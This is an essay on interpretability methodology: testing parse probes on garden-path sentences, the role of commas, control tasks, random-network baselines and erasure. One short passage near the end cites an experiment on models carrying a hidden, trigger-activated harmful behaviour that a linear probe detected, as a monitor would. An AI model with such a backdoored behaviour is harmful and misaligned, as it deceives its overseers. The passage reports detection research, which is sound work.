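When a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, readers can reasonably suppose that he was hunting the deer, even though the sentence doesn't say so. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", but they used no probe that could separate inference from parsing. Their questions therefore measure both, and the low scores don't mean that people misread the structure four times out of five.

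The same materials could be used to test a parse probe. After "While the man hunted the child", the probe could reasonably assign a lower probability to the link between verb and noun than after "While the man hunted the deer", because the child is less likely to turn out to be the object. With a comma after "hunted", neither noun can be the object, so any remaining difference between the two probabilities would be an effect of plausibility that the grammar does not justify.

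### Why a probe fails on an implausible sentence

A parse probe could give a low probability to the link between "devoured" and "ladder" in "After the guests devoured the ladder" for several reasons. The probe may have learned from its newspaper training text that verbs link to nouns that make sense with them. The model itself may not treat "ladder" as the object of "devoured", in which case the probe is decoding the hidden states correctly. Or the fragment may be so unlike the training text that the probe's output means little.

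Retraining the probe on text with randomly exchanged content words is one way to test whether it relies on meaning, because a suitable noun no longer reliably indicates a link in such text. If the retrained probe recovers the link after "devoured", the hidden states contained the structure and the first probe missed it. If it also fails, the problem is more likely in the model, although another method might still decode the information.

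The model's next-word predictions can help show whether the problem is in the model's analysis or in the probe. If "was" becomes more likely relative to a comma when "ladder" replaces "meal", the model's analysis probably depends on plausibility. If the preference for the comma stays the same, the problem is more likely to be in the probe.

"After the guests dined the ladder" helps show whether a probe relies on plausibility or fails because the input is unfamiliar. A probe that links words because they suit each other will correctly reject a link between "dined" and "ladder", since ladders have nothing to do with dining. A probe that fails because the input is strange should do no better here than on "devoured the ladder", and may also give some probability to RIGHT-ARC, which is wrong on both readings.

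"Arrived the bill" is similar, because people don't arrive bills. Hanna and Mueller suggest that implausibility caused the probe's errors there. If so, it can't be because the probe only links nouns to verbs that suit them, since that would have produced the right answer. The strangeness of the input could still explain the errors.

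## Missing commas and unusual punctuation

A comma after "arrived" removes much of the strangeness of "After the politician arrived the bill". The structure is clear with or without the comma, because "the bill" can't be the object of "arrived", but writers rarely leave the comma out. Hanna and Mueller suggest that the missing comma may be one reason their probe did poorly on such fragments.

Putting the comma back makes the fragment normal, but it also gives the probe another way to find the answer. A comma between a verb and a noun phrase usually means that the noun phrase is not the verb's object, so a probe could get "arrived, the bill" right by detecting the comma, even if it detected nothing about the verb.

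The parse probe does not receive the comma's hidden state, but the comma can still affect the noun's. Models do represent punctuation marks. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists a feature that responds to commas, full stops, dashes and some short words that mark the boundary of a clause or sentence.

Missing commas affect people too. Earlier reading experiments found that readers slow down at a noun phrase directly after an intransitive verb, as if they had briefly taken it as the verb's object. Staub (2007), in *The parser doesn't ignore intransitivity, after all*, reproduced the slowdown with eye tracking but attributed it to the missing comma rather than to a misreading of the sentence. So difficulty at "the bill" does not by itself show that a reader or a language model has taken it as an object.

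### Crossing the comma with the verb and the noun

To separate these explanations, a researcher could independently vary whether there is a comma, whether the verb can take an object, and whether the noun would be a plausible object. This gives eight fragments of the form "After the guests ate/dined(,) the meal/ladder".

The verb that can take an object should be one like "ate", which doesn't require one. "After the guests devoured, the meal" is ungrammatical because "devoured" needs an object and the comma separates it from the only candidate, so no answer from the probe would be correct. Without the comma, "devoured the meal" is still useful as an anchor, because the verb must be linked to "the meal".

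The verb and the noun can be linked in only two of the eight fragments, "ate the meal" and "ate the ladder".

Hanna and Mueller's output score compared the probability of "was" with that of a comma, but a model's use of commas also depends on the punctuation of the preceding text. When Ding had models continue a new sentence after a garden-path sentence that lacked its comma, up to 29% of the continuations were also garden-path sentences without a comma, compared with 0.2 to 2.4% when the first sentence had its comma. The surprisal of the main clause's verb, which Ding also used, is a better score because it doesn't require the model to choose punctuation. High surprisal means that the model treated the noun as an object.

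The table gives invented scores for the four fragments with "meal". The first number in each cell is the probe's link probability. The second is the output score, rescaled using separate anchor sentences so that 0 means an object is impossible and 1 means it is certain.

| Explanation | ate the meal | ate, the meal | dined the meal | dined, the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and model both work | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
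| Probe error | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.05 | 0.40 / 0.05 |
| Model error | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Probe relies on the comma | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.60 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

The probe's scores are nearly the same in the last two rows. In both, the probe links "dined" to "meal" unless there is a comma. The output score distinguishes the rows because it is too high for "dined the meal" only if the model, not just the probe, has made the mistake. A researcher who ran only the probe, or tested only fragments with commas, could not tell the two rows apart.

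As in the earlier test with these nouns, replacing "meal" with "ladder" shows whether meaning contributes to the error. If the link probability after "dined" stays at 0.60, the error more likely comes from the unusual string, or from how often a verb is linked to the next noun in the probe's training text.

If a probe succeeds only when commas are present, this design cannot show whether it is detecting the comma or just failing on unusual strings. Distinguishing the two requires sentences in which the commas suggest the wrong structure. In "After the guests devoured, with obvious relish, the meal", commas separate the verb from the noun, but "the meal" is still the object. A probe that relies on commas should wrongly reject the link between "devoured" and "meal". Testing the same sentence without its commas would show how much of the error comes from the greater distance between the two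 words.

Pronouns can make a sentence unambiguous without a comma. Ding's materials include "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", where "they" cannot be the object of "hunted" because English would require "them". A parse probe should reject a link between the verb and the pronoun in "hunted they" and favour one in "hunted them". A probe that relied only on commas would fail this test, but one that used the pronoun's form, which is another surface cue, could pass.

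### Studies that ran parts of this design

The full design is a proposal. Several studies have crossed the comma with the verb, but most measured only output probabilities, as Hu and colleagues did in their NP/Z test.

*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. All four models it tested gave the main verb a lower probability when the comma was missing. Only the large LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, showed a smaller effect after intransitive verbs. The other models responded to the comma, but the test did not show that they responded to whether the verb was transitive. Their behavior resembles the "model error" row of the table.

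GPT-2 does better. In the comma-free pairs from *Darkness Visible*, its surprisal at the word meant to settle the structure was higher after the transitive verb in 10 of 15 cases, with a median difference of 3.1 bits. So a model can use the verb's grammar even when a comma is missing. But Pythia-70m is smaller than GPT-2, and its own predictions after "arrived the bill" barely favored either structure.

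Ding comes closest to the proposed design, crossing the comma and the verb in 24 models and examining hidden states in some of them. One experiment built on the finding that a garden-path sentence makes a model more likely to treat nouns as objects in the next sentence. Ding replaced the hidden states of "the deer" after "hunted" with those of the same words after "slept", with no comma in either sentence. This left only 4 to 47% of the effect in the seven models tested. So even without a comma, the noun's hidden states must differ between the two verbs in a way that affects later predictions.

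In another experiment, Ding edited the noun's hidden states along a single direction meant to turn an object into a subject. When both the objects and the subjects used to find the direction came from sentences without commas, the edit left 50 to 92% of the effect and worked better than edits in random directions in only three of seven models. When the subjects came from sentences with commas instead, the edit left 31 to 74% and worked better than random directions in all seven. The second direction seems to capture grammatical role better, but some of its advantage may have come from punctuation, because it also separates sentences with a comma from those without.

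Ding's linear probe avoided this confound because all of its training examples lacked the comma. Its high accuracy on versions with the comma therefore cannot come from using the comma as a cue. Ding did not test the probe on nouns that varied in plausibility, which is the third factor of the design.

### Parsers that depend on punctuation

Automatic parsers had a similar problem before anyone built parse probes for large language models. Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018), in *Nightmare at test time*, took Wall Street Journal sentences from the Penn Treebank and either removed the punctuation or inserted extra commas and full stops at random. Neither change affects the correct links between the words. They tested five parsers, along with a version of the neural Uppsala parser that ignored commas and full stops in both training and testing. The scores are the percentage of words with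 the right head and the right type of link:

| Parser | Normal text | No punctuation | Many extra marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala parser | 91.8 | 86.9 | 79.4 |
| TurboParser (older, not neural) | 89.4 | 85.2 | 80.2 |
| Uppsala parser, ignoring commas and full stops | 89.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 |

Removing punctuation raised the Uppsala parser's error rate from 8.2% to 13.1%, an increase of about 60%. The version that ignored commas and full stops had an error rate of 10.2%. Much of the information that the ordinary parser got from punctuation was therefore also in the words, but the parser had not learned to extract it from them. Using punctuation still lowered the error rate on normal text by two percentage points.

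Søgaard and colleagues conclude that neural parsers are more sensitive to punctuation than older ones, but this depends on how we measure sensitivity. The three neural parsers' error rates rose by 42 to 60%, and the two older parsers' by 37 to 40%. In percentage points, the increases were almost the same, at 4.5 to 5.4 for the neural parsers and 4.2 to 5.3 for the older ones. The neural parsers' relative increases were larger partly because most of them made fewer errors to begin with.

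They also argue that parsers should cope with odd punctuation because people do. Staub's result complicates this argument for garden-path sentences, because a missing comma slowed readers even when it did not lead them to a wrong analysis.

### What attachment scores leave out

Standard parsing scores ignore punctuation marks, so a parser isn't penalized for giving a comma the wrong head. But the marks are still in the input, and the parser can use them to find the heads of the words around them. A good attachment score on newspaper text may therefore depend partly on the commas. Hanna and Mueller measured their parse probe's attachment scores only on newspaper text, so the scores don't show how well the probe would do without commas.

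The annotation of punctuation can also affect what a parse probe learns. In the scheme that Søgaard and colleagues describe, a comma depends either on the word to its left or on the root of the sentence. The root of "After the politician arrived, the bill passed" is "passed". If the comma depends on "passed", it has to stay on the parser's stack between "arrived" and "bill" until "passed" appears, so the parser never makes a decision about those two words. If the comma depends on "arrived", the parser can remove it first, and "arrived" and "bill" become a training example with GEN as the correct action. Removing all punctuation from the trees also produces this training example.

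With the first kind of annotation, the probe would be trained on very few verbs next to the subject of a new clause, which would strengthen its tendency to link "arrived" to "bill". Adding a comma to the test fragment would not help, because Hanna and Mueller apply the probe directly to the verb and the noun, and that kind of pair would still be missing from its training data. An attachment score would not reveal the problem, since the parser would never need the probe's output for such pairs.

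### What models store at punctuation marks

A comma may also help the model itself, because models seem to collect information about the preceding text at punctuation marks. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a system to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden states of a single token. This worked best for punctuation marks and words like "the", and worst for nouns.

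They then deleted all punctuation from two benchmarks and tested four models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. On BABILong, where a model has to find facts scattered through a long text, it fell by 2.9 to 5.1 points. These losses are weak evidence that models store context at punctuation marks, because deleting punctuation also removes information about where sentences end and makes the text less like the models' training data.

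Changing the hidden states avoids this problem because it leaves the text intact. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as whether Harry is round if he is tall and tall people are round. They set the hidden states at full stops and question marks to zero, one layer at a time. In a second test, they kept only those states and set all the others to zero.

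In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, accuracy was low without the punctuation states and high with only those states. This was true of only one of 24 layers in DeepSeek and of none in Gemma. The prompts end with a question mark, which may explain part of the GPT-2 result. A left-to-right model normally computes its answer from the last token, so that token would matter in the later layers even if it weren't punctuation.

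The evidence from full stops is more informative. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the hidden state at a prompt's first full stop with the corresponding state from another prompt, then asked about the other prompt's first sentence. DeepSeek's answer matched the other prompt about 60% of the time when they made the swap at layer 4, and about 20% at most other layers. This suggests that the full stop carried a summary of its sentence at layer 4. The swap hardly changed Gemma's answers.

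If Pythia-70m uses commas in a similar way, the comma in "After the politician arrived, the bill" could both mark a boundary and be where the model gathers information about the first clause. The hidden state for "bill" would then reflect the structure better with the comma than without it, and an improvement in the probe's score would come from a better analysis in the model rather than a shortcut in the probe. GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma differ enough that this would have to be tested on Pythia-70m itself.

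### Probes on the last token

Probes for properties of a whole sentence often use only the hidden state of its last token, which is usually a full stop. Truth probes commonly work this way, and so does the grammaticality probe of Wang and colleagues. This is sensible in a left-to-right model, because only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence, but it also makes the probe sensitive to the final punctuation mark. If the true statements in a training set all ended in a full stop and the false ones did not, a probe could classify them perfectly without detecting truth.

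David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that changing the final punctuation mark shifts the hidden state that a last-token probe uses, whereas a typo's effect mostly fades within about ten tokens. The comma in "arrived, the bill" is only two tokens before "bill", so it may still strongly affect the noun's hidden state when the parse probe is applied.

### Truth probes on altered statements

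Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well probes separate true from false statements when the wording or punctuation changes. They used ten models and four datasets, and altered the statements in several ways:

- one to five typos at random positions
- stray punctuation marks, from one every 25 characters to one every 5
- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
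- translation into French or Spanish
- negation, which reverses whether the statement is true

They trained new probes on each altered version instead of reusing those trained on the original statements. A low score is therefore more likely due to the hidden states than to a probe not having been trained on such text.

For each version, they compared the probe's AUC with the average perplexity of the statements, which is higher when the model assigns the text lower probability. On a dataset of simple factual statements, linear and nonlinear probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96. So did a third method, which involved asking the model whether the statement was correct and using its output probabilities. All three got worse as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the nonlinear probe and −0.64 for the model's answers. For typos, stray punctuation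 and unusual word order, the nonlinear probe's AUC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity.

The slopes are most useful for comparing how steeply the scores fall. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but some are well below −1, which is impossible if both variables are standardised in the usual way. The slopes also vary a lot between models. On the same dataset, the nonlinear probe's slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. On MMLU, both Gemma models had slightly positive slopes, with margins of error at least as large as the slopes. The claim that truth representations degrade in every model is therefore too strong.

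The model's own answers got worse along with the probes, so the results look more like model error than probe error. Two features of the design make this less certain. Random typos can change a name or a number, so an altered statement may have a different truth value or no clear meaning. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so the probe would have missed the information if it had moved to a different layer.

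By contrast, the retrained nonlinear probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals. Earlier research had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues conclude that the probes caused the earlier failures, not the models' representations.

The same approach would help with the parse probe. A researcher could remove the commas from the Wall Street Journal text, run it through Pythia-70m again and train a new probe on the hidden states. The links between words would stay the same, but the training data would now include many clauses that end in a verb and lead straight into the subject of the next clause. If the new probe rejected the link in "arrived the bill", the hidden states must have contained the necessary information, which the original probe failed to use. If the new probe still favoured the link, the model would be the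 more likely source of the error.

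## Errors that unambiguous sentences cannot reveal, and the controls that can

Suppose a parse probe gives the object link a probability close to 1 after every verb like "rejected" and close to 0 after every verb like "arrived". The probe discriminates between the two kinds of verb almost perfectly, but it could still mislead us about the language model. The probe may have learned from its training text which verbs take objects, or it may detect information that the model never uses. The test score would be the same either way, so researchers need controls that change the probe's training data, its labels or the model.

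### A probe that looks up the verb

A lookup table of verbs would pass the same test. It would list "rejected" with the object link, "arrived" with GEN, and "signed" with how often it takes an object in the newspaper text, and it would ignore the rest of the sentence. The table would get all the unambiguous items right because Hanna and Mueller made them by swapping the verb.

A trained probe can act like this table in two ways. It can memorise the verbs in its training text, since a hidden state usually still reveals which word it belongs to. Or the model's vector for a verb may indicate whether the verb takes an object, so the probe can give the right answer even for verbs that were not in its training text.

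In *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*, Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on verb vectors to predict which sentence patterns a verb allows. For example, "break" allows "The cup broke", but "cut" does not allow "The bread cut". They tested the probes only on verbs left out of training. With BERT, the best probe was 97.7% accurate on this pattern. In 2019, Kann and colleagues had reached 85.5% with a single fixed vector for each verb, while always answering "no" would have scored 66%.

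BERT's figure is probably inflated. For every layer above the embeddings, Yi and colleagues averaged a verb's hidden states over grammatical example sentences, which can include one like "The cup broke" only if the verb allows that pattern. Fixed vectors don't have this problem, so the older result is better evidence that part of a verb's grammar is available without a surrounding sentence.

Leaving the test verbs out of the probe's training text rules out a memorised list of verbs, but not a lookup based on the verb's own vector. It also removes a lot of training text when the verb is as common in newspapers as "said". Choosing test verbs that are rare in the treebank would remove less.

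*Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT* (2020) uses invented verbs instead of known ones. It fine-tunes BERT on a sentence with an invented verb in one grammatical pattern, then measures the probability BERT assigns to the verb in a related pattern. The fine-tuning sentence gives the verb a known grammar, which an invented verb like "blicked" lacks without such training.

### What the surrounding words add

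A researcher can train a baseline probe on the embeddings, as Hanna and Mueller did, to measure how well a lookup could perform.

But subtracting the baseline's score can hide what a layer adds. Suppose the verb alone determines the answer to 80 of 100 test items, and the other 20 require context. If the baseline, a probe on the embeddings, guesses between two answers on those 20, it gets 80 + 10 = 90 right. Now suppose a later layer represents the context perfectly but has lost the information needed for 20 of the verb items. A probe on that layer gets the 20 context items and 60 verb items right, and guesses half of the remaining 20 correctly. It also scores 90, so the difference is zero, although the layer contains information that the embeddings lack.

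Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solved this by giving the embedding to both probes:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}([B; h]) - \text{score}([B; 0])$$

Here $B$ is the embedding, $h$ is the hidden state, and the zeros take the place of the hidden state. In the example, the probe with both inputs gets all 100 items right, so the gain is 10 points.

They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. Its second layer contributed 0.04 bits less information about part of speech than its first when measured by subtraction, and 0.02 bits less with the new method. Context matters much more for relations between words. The two layers added 1.00 and 0.87 bits to what the embeddings provide about the type of grammatical relation between a word and its head, compared with about 0.2 bits for part of speech.

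Even when a probe must name the relation between two linked words, the words alone provide much of the information it needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) measured how well probes could do this in English. Without any input, the uncertainty about the relation was 4.48 bits. Fixed word vectors reduced it to 1.00 bit, and a multilingual version of BERT reduced it to 0.45.

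The conditional method cannot show a gain on Hanna and Mueller's unambiguous items, because the verb determines every answer. It needs items that share a verb but differ in structure, such as one containing "signed the bill." and another containing "signed, the bill". The earlier contrast that varies the verb and the comma independently uses the same idea.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity to measure how much of a probe's score could come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's hidden states to predict 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence.

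ELMo's training could not have produced these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |

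The large MLP learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Shrinking it lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, so most of its capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, then the most common way to regularize probes, did not reliably make MLPs more selective.

Selectivity was even lower for links between words. That control task assigned each word one of three arbitrary rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. An MLP was 92.3% accurate on the real links and 93.0% on the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of −0.7. Hanna and Mueller's parse probe is also an MLP that receives two hidden states, so its attachment score on newspaper text needs a similar control.

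A control task is informative only if the test words also occur in training. Yi and colleagues gave each verb a random label and found a selectivity of 42 points for their linear probe. But their test verbs never occurred in training, so no probe could have learned their random labels, and selectivity would have been high however much the probe could memorise. A control task therefore doesn't add a second check when the test verbs are already held out of training.

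Shuffling the labels of individual examples has the same weakness. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) does this on 13 models, with probes that sort the evidence available for an answer into three classes. Accuracy fell from 69–91% to about 33%, which is chance. But shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new examples, so almost any probe should score at chance. The check can expose a leak between training and test data, but not a probe that relies on memorised words.

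*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses two stricter controls in a study of word categories in Pythia-160M. The first shuffles labels only among tokens that match in frequency, length and other surface properties. The second is a probe trained on those surface properties alone. A category probe has to beat both controls before its success counts as evidence about meaning.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) recommends a similar comparison for probes meant to detect whether a model's training data included a benchmark's questions. A probe that learns to separate two sets of items will use any difference between them, so Braun compares it with the best classifier that uses only surface differences. For garden-path items, such a classifier could use the length and frequency of the verbs. This baseline is also an estimate, and in one of Braun's tests the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once the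 analysis included the baseline's uncertainty. With 24 items per condition, the same problem could easily arise for a parse probe.

### The dispute over control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks strip out ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has the same tag in every sentence. The ideal solution is a lookup table that returns a word's training label, or the most common label if the word is new. A control task therefore measures how well a probe memorises words, which is only a small part of what a probe has to do with real language.

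In garden-path sentences, the correct action after "signed the bill" varies from sentence to sentence. A control task that gives "signed" one fixed action removes that variation. High selectivity would make it less likely that the probe had memorised a list of verbs, but it would not show how the probe handles the ambiguous cases.

They also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation at all, since knowing a language includes remembering facts about words, such as that "arrived" takes no object. But it matters where such a fact is stored. If it is in the model's vectors, the probe has detected something about the model, whereas a fact stored only in the probe's weights was learned from the treebank.

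Pimentel and colleagues' more radical claim is that researchers should always use the most accurate probe. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's structure than the sentence itself does. A sufficiently powerful probe could work out the structure from the words alone, so its success would be evidence about English rather than about the model. A model can, however, make the structure easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

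In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed counting how many bits it takes to describe both the probe and the labels. A memorised list gets longer with every verb, whereas a rule that uses one direction in the hidden states stays the same length. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks and simple probes, and suggest adding this measure when the complexity of the probe is in doubt.

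Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found another problem. If accuracy on a control task depended only on the probe, replacing the model's weights with random numbers should not change it. They tested this on GPT-2:

| Method | Real tags, trained model | Random tags, trained model | Real tags, random model | Random tags, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
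| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

The MLP probe's accuracy on random tags dropped by 24 points, so it depended heavily on the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang had partly anticipated this when they found higher selectivity on ELMo's second layer than on its first and suggested that words were harder to identify in the second layer.

In the last row, two controls give conflicting results for the prompting method, in which Li and colleagues trained a set of vectors, placed them before the text, and had GPT-2 itself produce the tag. On the trained model, the method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points, which suggests that it learns too much by itself. But on the random model it was barely better than always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns little by itself. Low selectivity can therefore mean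 that a method makes good use of the trained model's ability to distinguish words. It is safest to compare selectivity only between probes on the same hidden states.

### Networks with random weights

A random network is a negative control because it has never learned grammar. Whatever a probe decodes from it must come from the words, the network's architecture or the probe's own training. Testing a grammaticality probe at the word before an error is also a negative control, but it changes where in the sentence the probe is tested instead of changing the model.

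Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained recurrent network. An MLP probe predicted part of speech with 97.1% accuracy from this network and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer. Li and colleagues found a much larger difference between trained and untrained networks because they randomised all of GPT-2, including its word vectors. A control that keeps the trained word vectors measures what the later layers add to the information about individual words, while one that randomises everything measures what training adds overall.

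*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Its name comes from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to find a response to human emotions in a dead fish. The test runs the complete probing procedure on $B$ random networks and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one}}{B + 1}$$

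If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained model, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for part of speech significantly beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers. The paper warns that the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because the embeddings already contain much of it and random layers preserve it.

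A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m and randomised the layers above them. A linear probe on the embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. Probes did significantly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so the trained layers had added some geographical information, but the embeddings already contained much of it.

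For a parse probe, a researcher could keep Pythia-70m's embeddings, randomise its six layers, retrain the probe and run the unambiguous items. A probe that only looks up the verb should do about as well on the random network as on the trained one. If the probe passes the items with a comma only on the trained network, that network's layers have probably contributed some information about structure.

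Random vectors are a weaker control than a random network. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares its probe with one trained on random numbers that match the spread of BERT's vectors. These numbers contain no information about which word they stand for, so a probe that only looks up verbs would easily pass this control.

The sparse features that Hanna and Mueller used as separate evidence need a random baseline too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on versions with random weights. They then had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, although they differed more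 for small models such as Pythia-70m.

The features of random and trained models differed more than their scores did. In random models, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. This supports Hanna and Mueller's more abstract features, such as the one for subjects of embedded clauses, more than it supports their detectors for individual words.

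Some methods do separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in the individual dimensions of hidden states. The method's average score was 0.76 to 0.84 for three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for random versions of them. Random networks are therefore useful for testing a method as well as a particular result.

### A property the training task did not need

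A model can also learn to represent a property that its task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They built a control dataset in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task.

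They trained one model on this dataset and another on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both for tense. For one type of recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the model that did not need tense for its task and 82.9% accurate on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The verbs that indicated tense in the probe's training data did not occur in its test data, so memorising words can't explain the result.

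Much of the information came from word vectors that the researchers took from earlier work. When they started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on a model trained on the full dataset fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But that was above chance, and the control dataset still made little difference (63.1% against 63.8%).

An artificial task gave the same result. The model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller models retained less of this information, perhaps because they had less capacity for anything the task did not require.

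Control datasets are hard to build for a language model because it is trained to predict all kinds of text. Removing every sentence that depends on whether a verb takes an object would leave very little English, and the researcher would have to retrain the model from scratch. Even so, a parse probe's high accuracy on unambiguous sentences doesn't show that the model needs the structure to predict the next word.

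For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger activates. A simple linear probe detected the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99. A reliable sign is enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, but a claim about how a model analyses sentences also requires evidence that the model uses the information.

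### Removing or editing the property

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the hidden states and measure how the output changes, as Elazar and colleagues did in their 2021 erasure experiments. The method removes the direction that a linear probe uses. It uses the same projection as boundary tilting, but applies it to the hidden state instead of the probe. Other directions may also carry the property, so researchers often repeat the procedure until no linear probe succeeds.

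Even then, a nonlinear probe or the model itself may still recover the property. Each step may also remove information about something else, so if next-word prediction gets worse after a researcher has removed 50 directions, losing the property may not be the reason.

A common control is to remove an equal amount at random. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) compares each targeted removal with the average of 10 random removals of the same size, drawn from all components. For sparse features, the random set should come from features that are active on the text. Otherwise the comparison is too easy, as it was for Hanna and Mueller's overlap figures.

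A removal that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Setting just one component to 0 leaves the output unchanged because the other still carries the input. A researcher who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. But setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

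The information that "rejected" has an object could similarly be present in the hidden states of both "rejected" and "bill", so removing it from one might have no effect. Inserting the information where it doesn't belong can reveal an effect that removing it missed. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "rejected the bill" and "arrived the bill", then copies the part of the hidden state that the probe uses from the first run into the second. If a comma becomes more likely after "arrived the bill", the copied part can influence the prediction.

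Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching can also mislead, because the edit can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The parse probe is nonlinear, so it has no single direction to remove or copy. Eisape and colleagues therefore edited hidden states in small steps along the probe's gradient. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a random network appear to carry out a chosen computation. Interventions therefore also need a random network as a control.

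### Matching the control to the error

| Possible error | Control | Result that reveals the error |
|---|---|---|
| The probe has memorised the test verbs | Leave those verbs out of its training text | Discrimination falls |
| The probe relies on the verb's own vector | Compare with the embeddings on items where a comma settles the structure | The hidden states add nothing |
| The probe can learn almost any labelling | Give each word a random label, with the same words in training and test | Accuracy is nearly as high as on the real labels |
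| The two sets of items differ on the surface | Train a classifier on surface features alone | It does as well as the probe |
| Test data have leaked into training | Shuffle the labels of individual examples | Accuracy stays above chance |
| The model's layers add nothing to its word vectors | Randomise the layers and keep the embeddings | The probe does equally well |
| The information is already in the output | Rank the items by logit margin | The margin does as well as the probe |
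| The training task did not need the property | Retrain the model on data where the property never varies | The probe does equally well |
| The model does not use the property | Remove it, insert it, and make random changes of the same size | The output changes no more than after the random changes |
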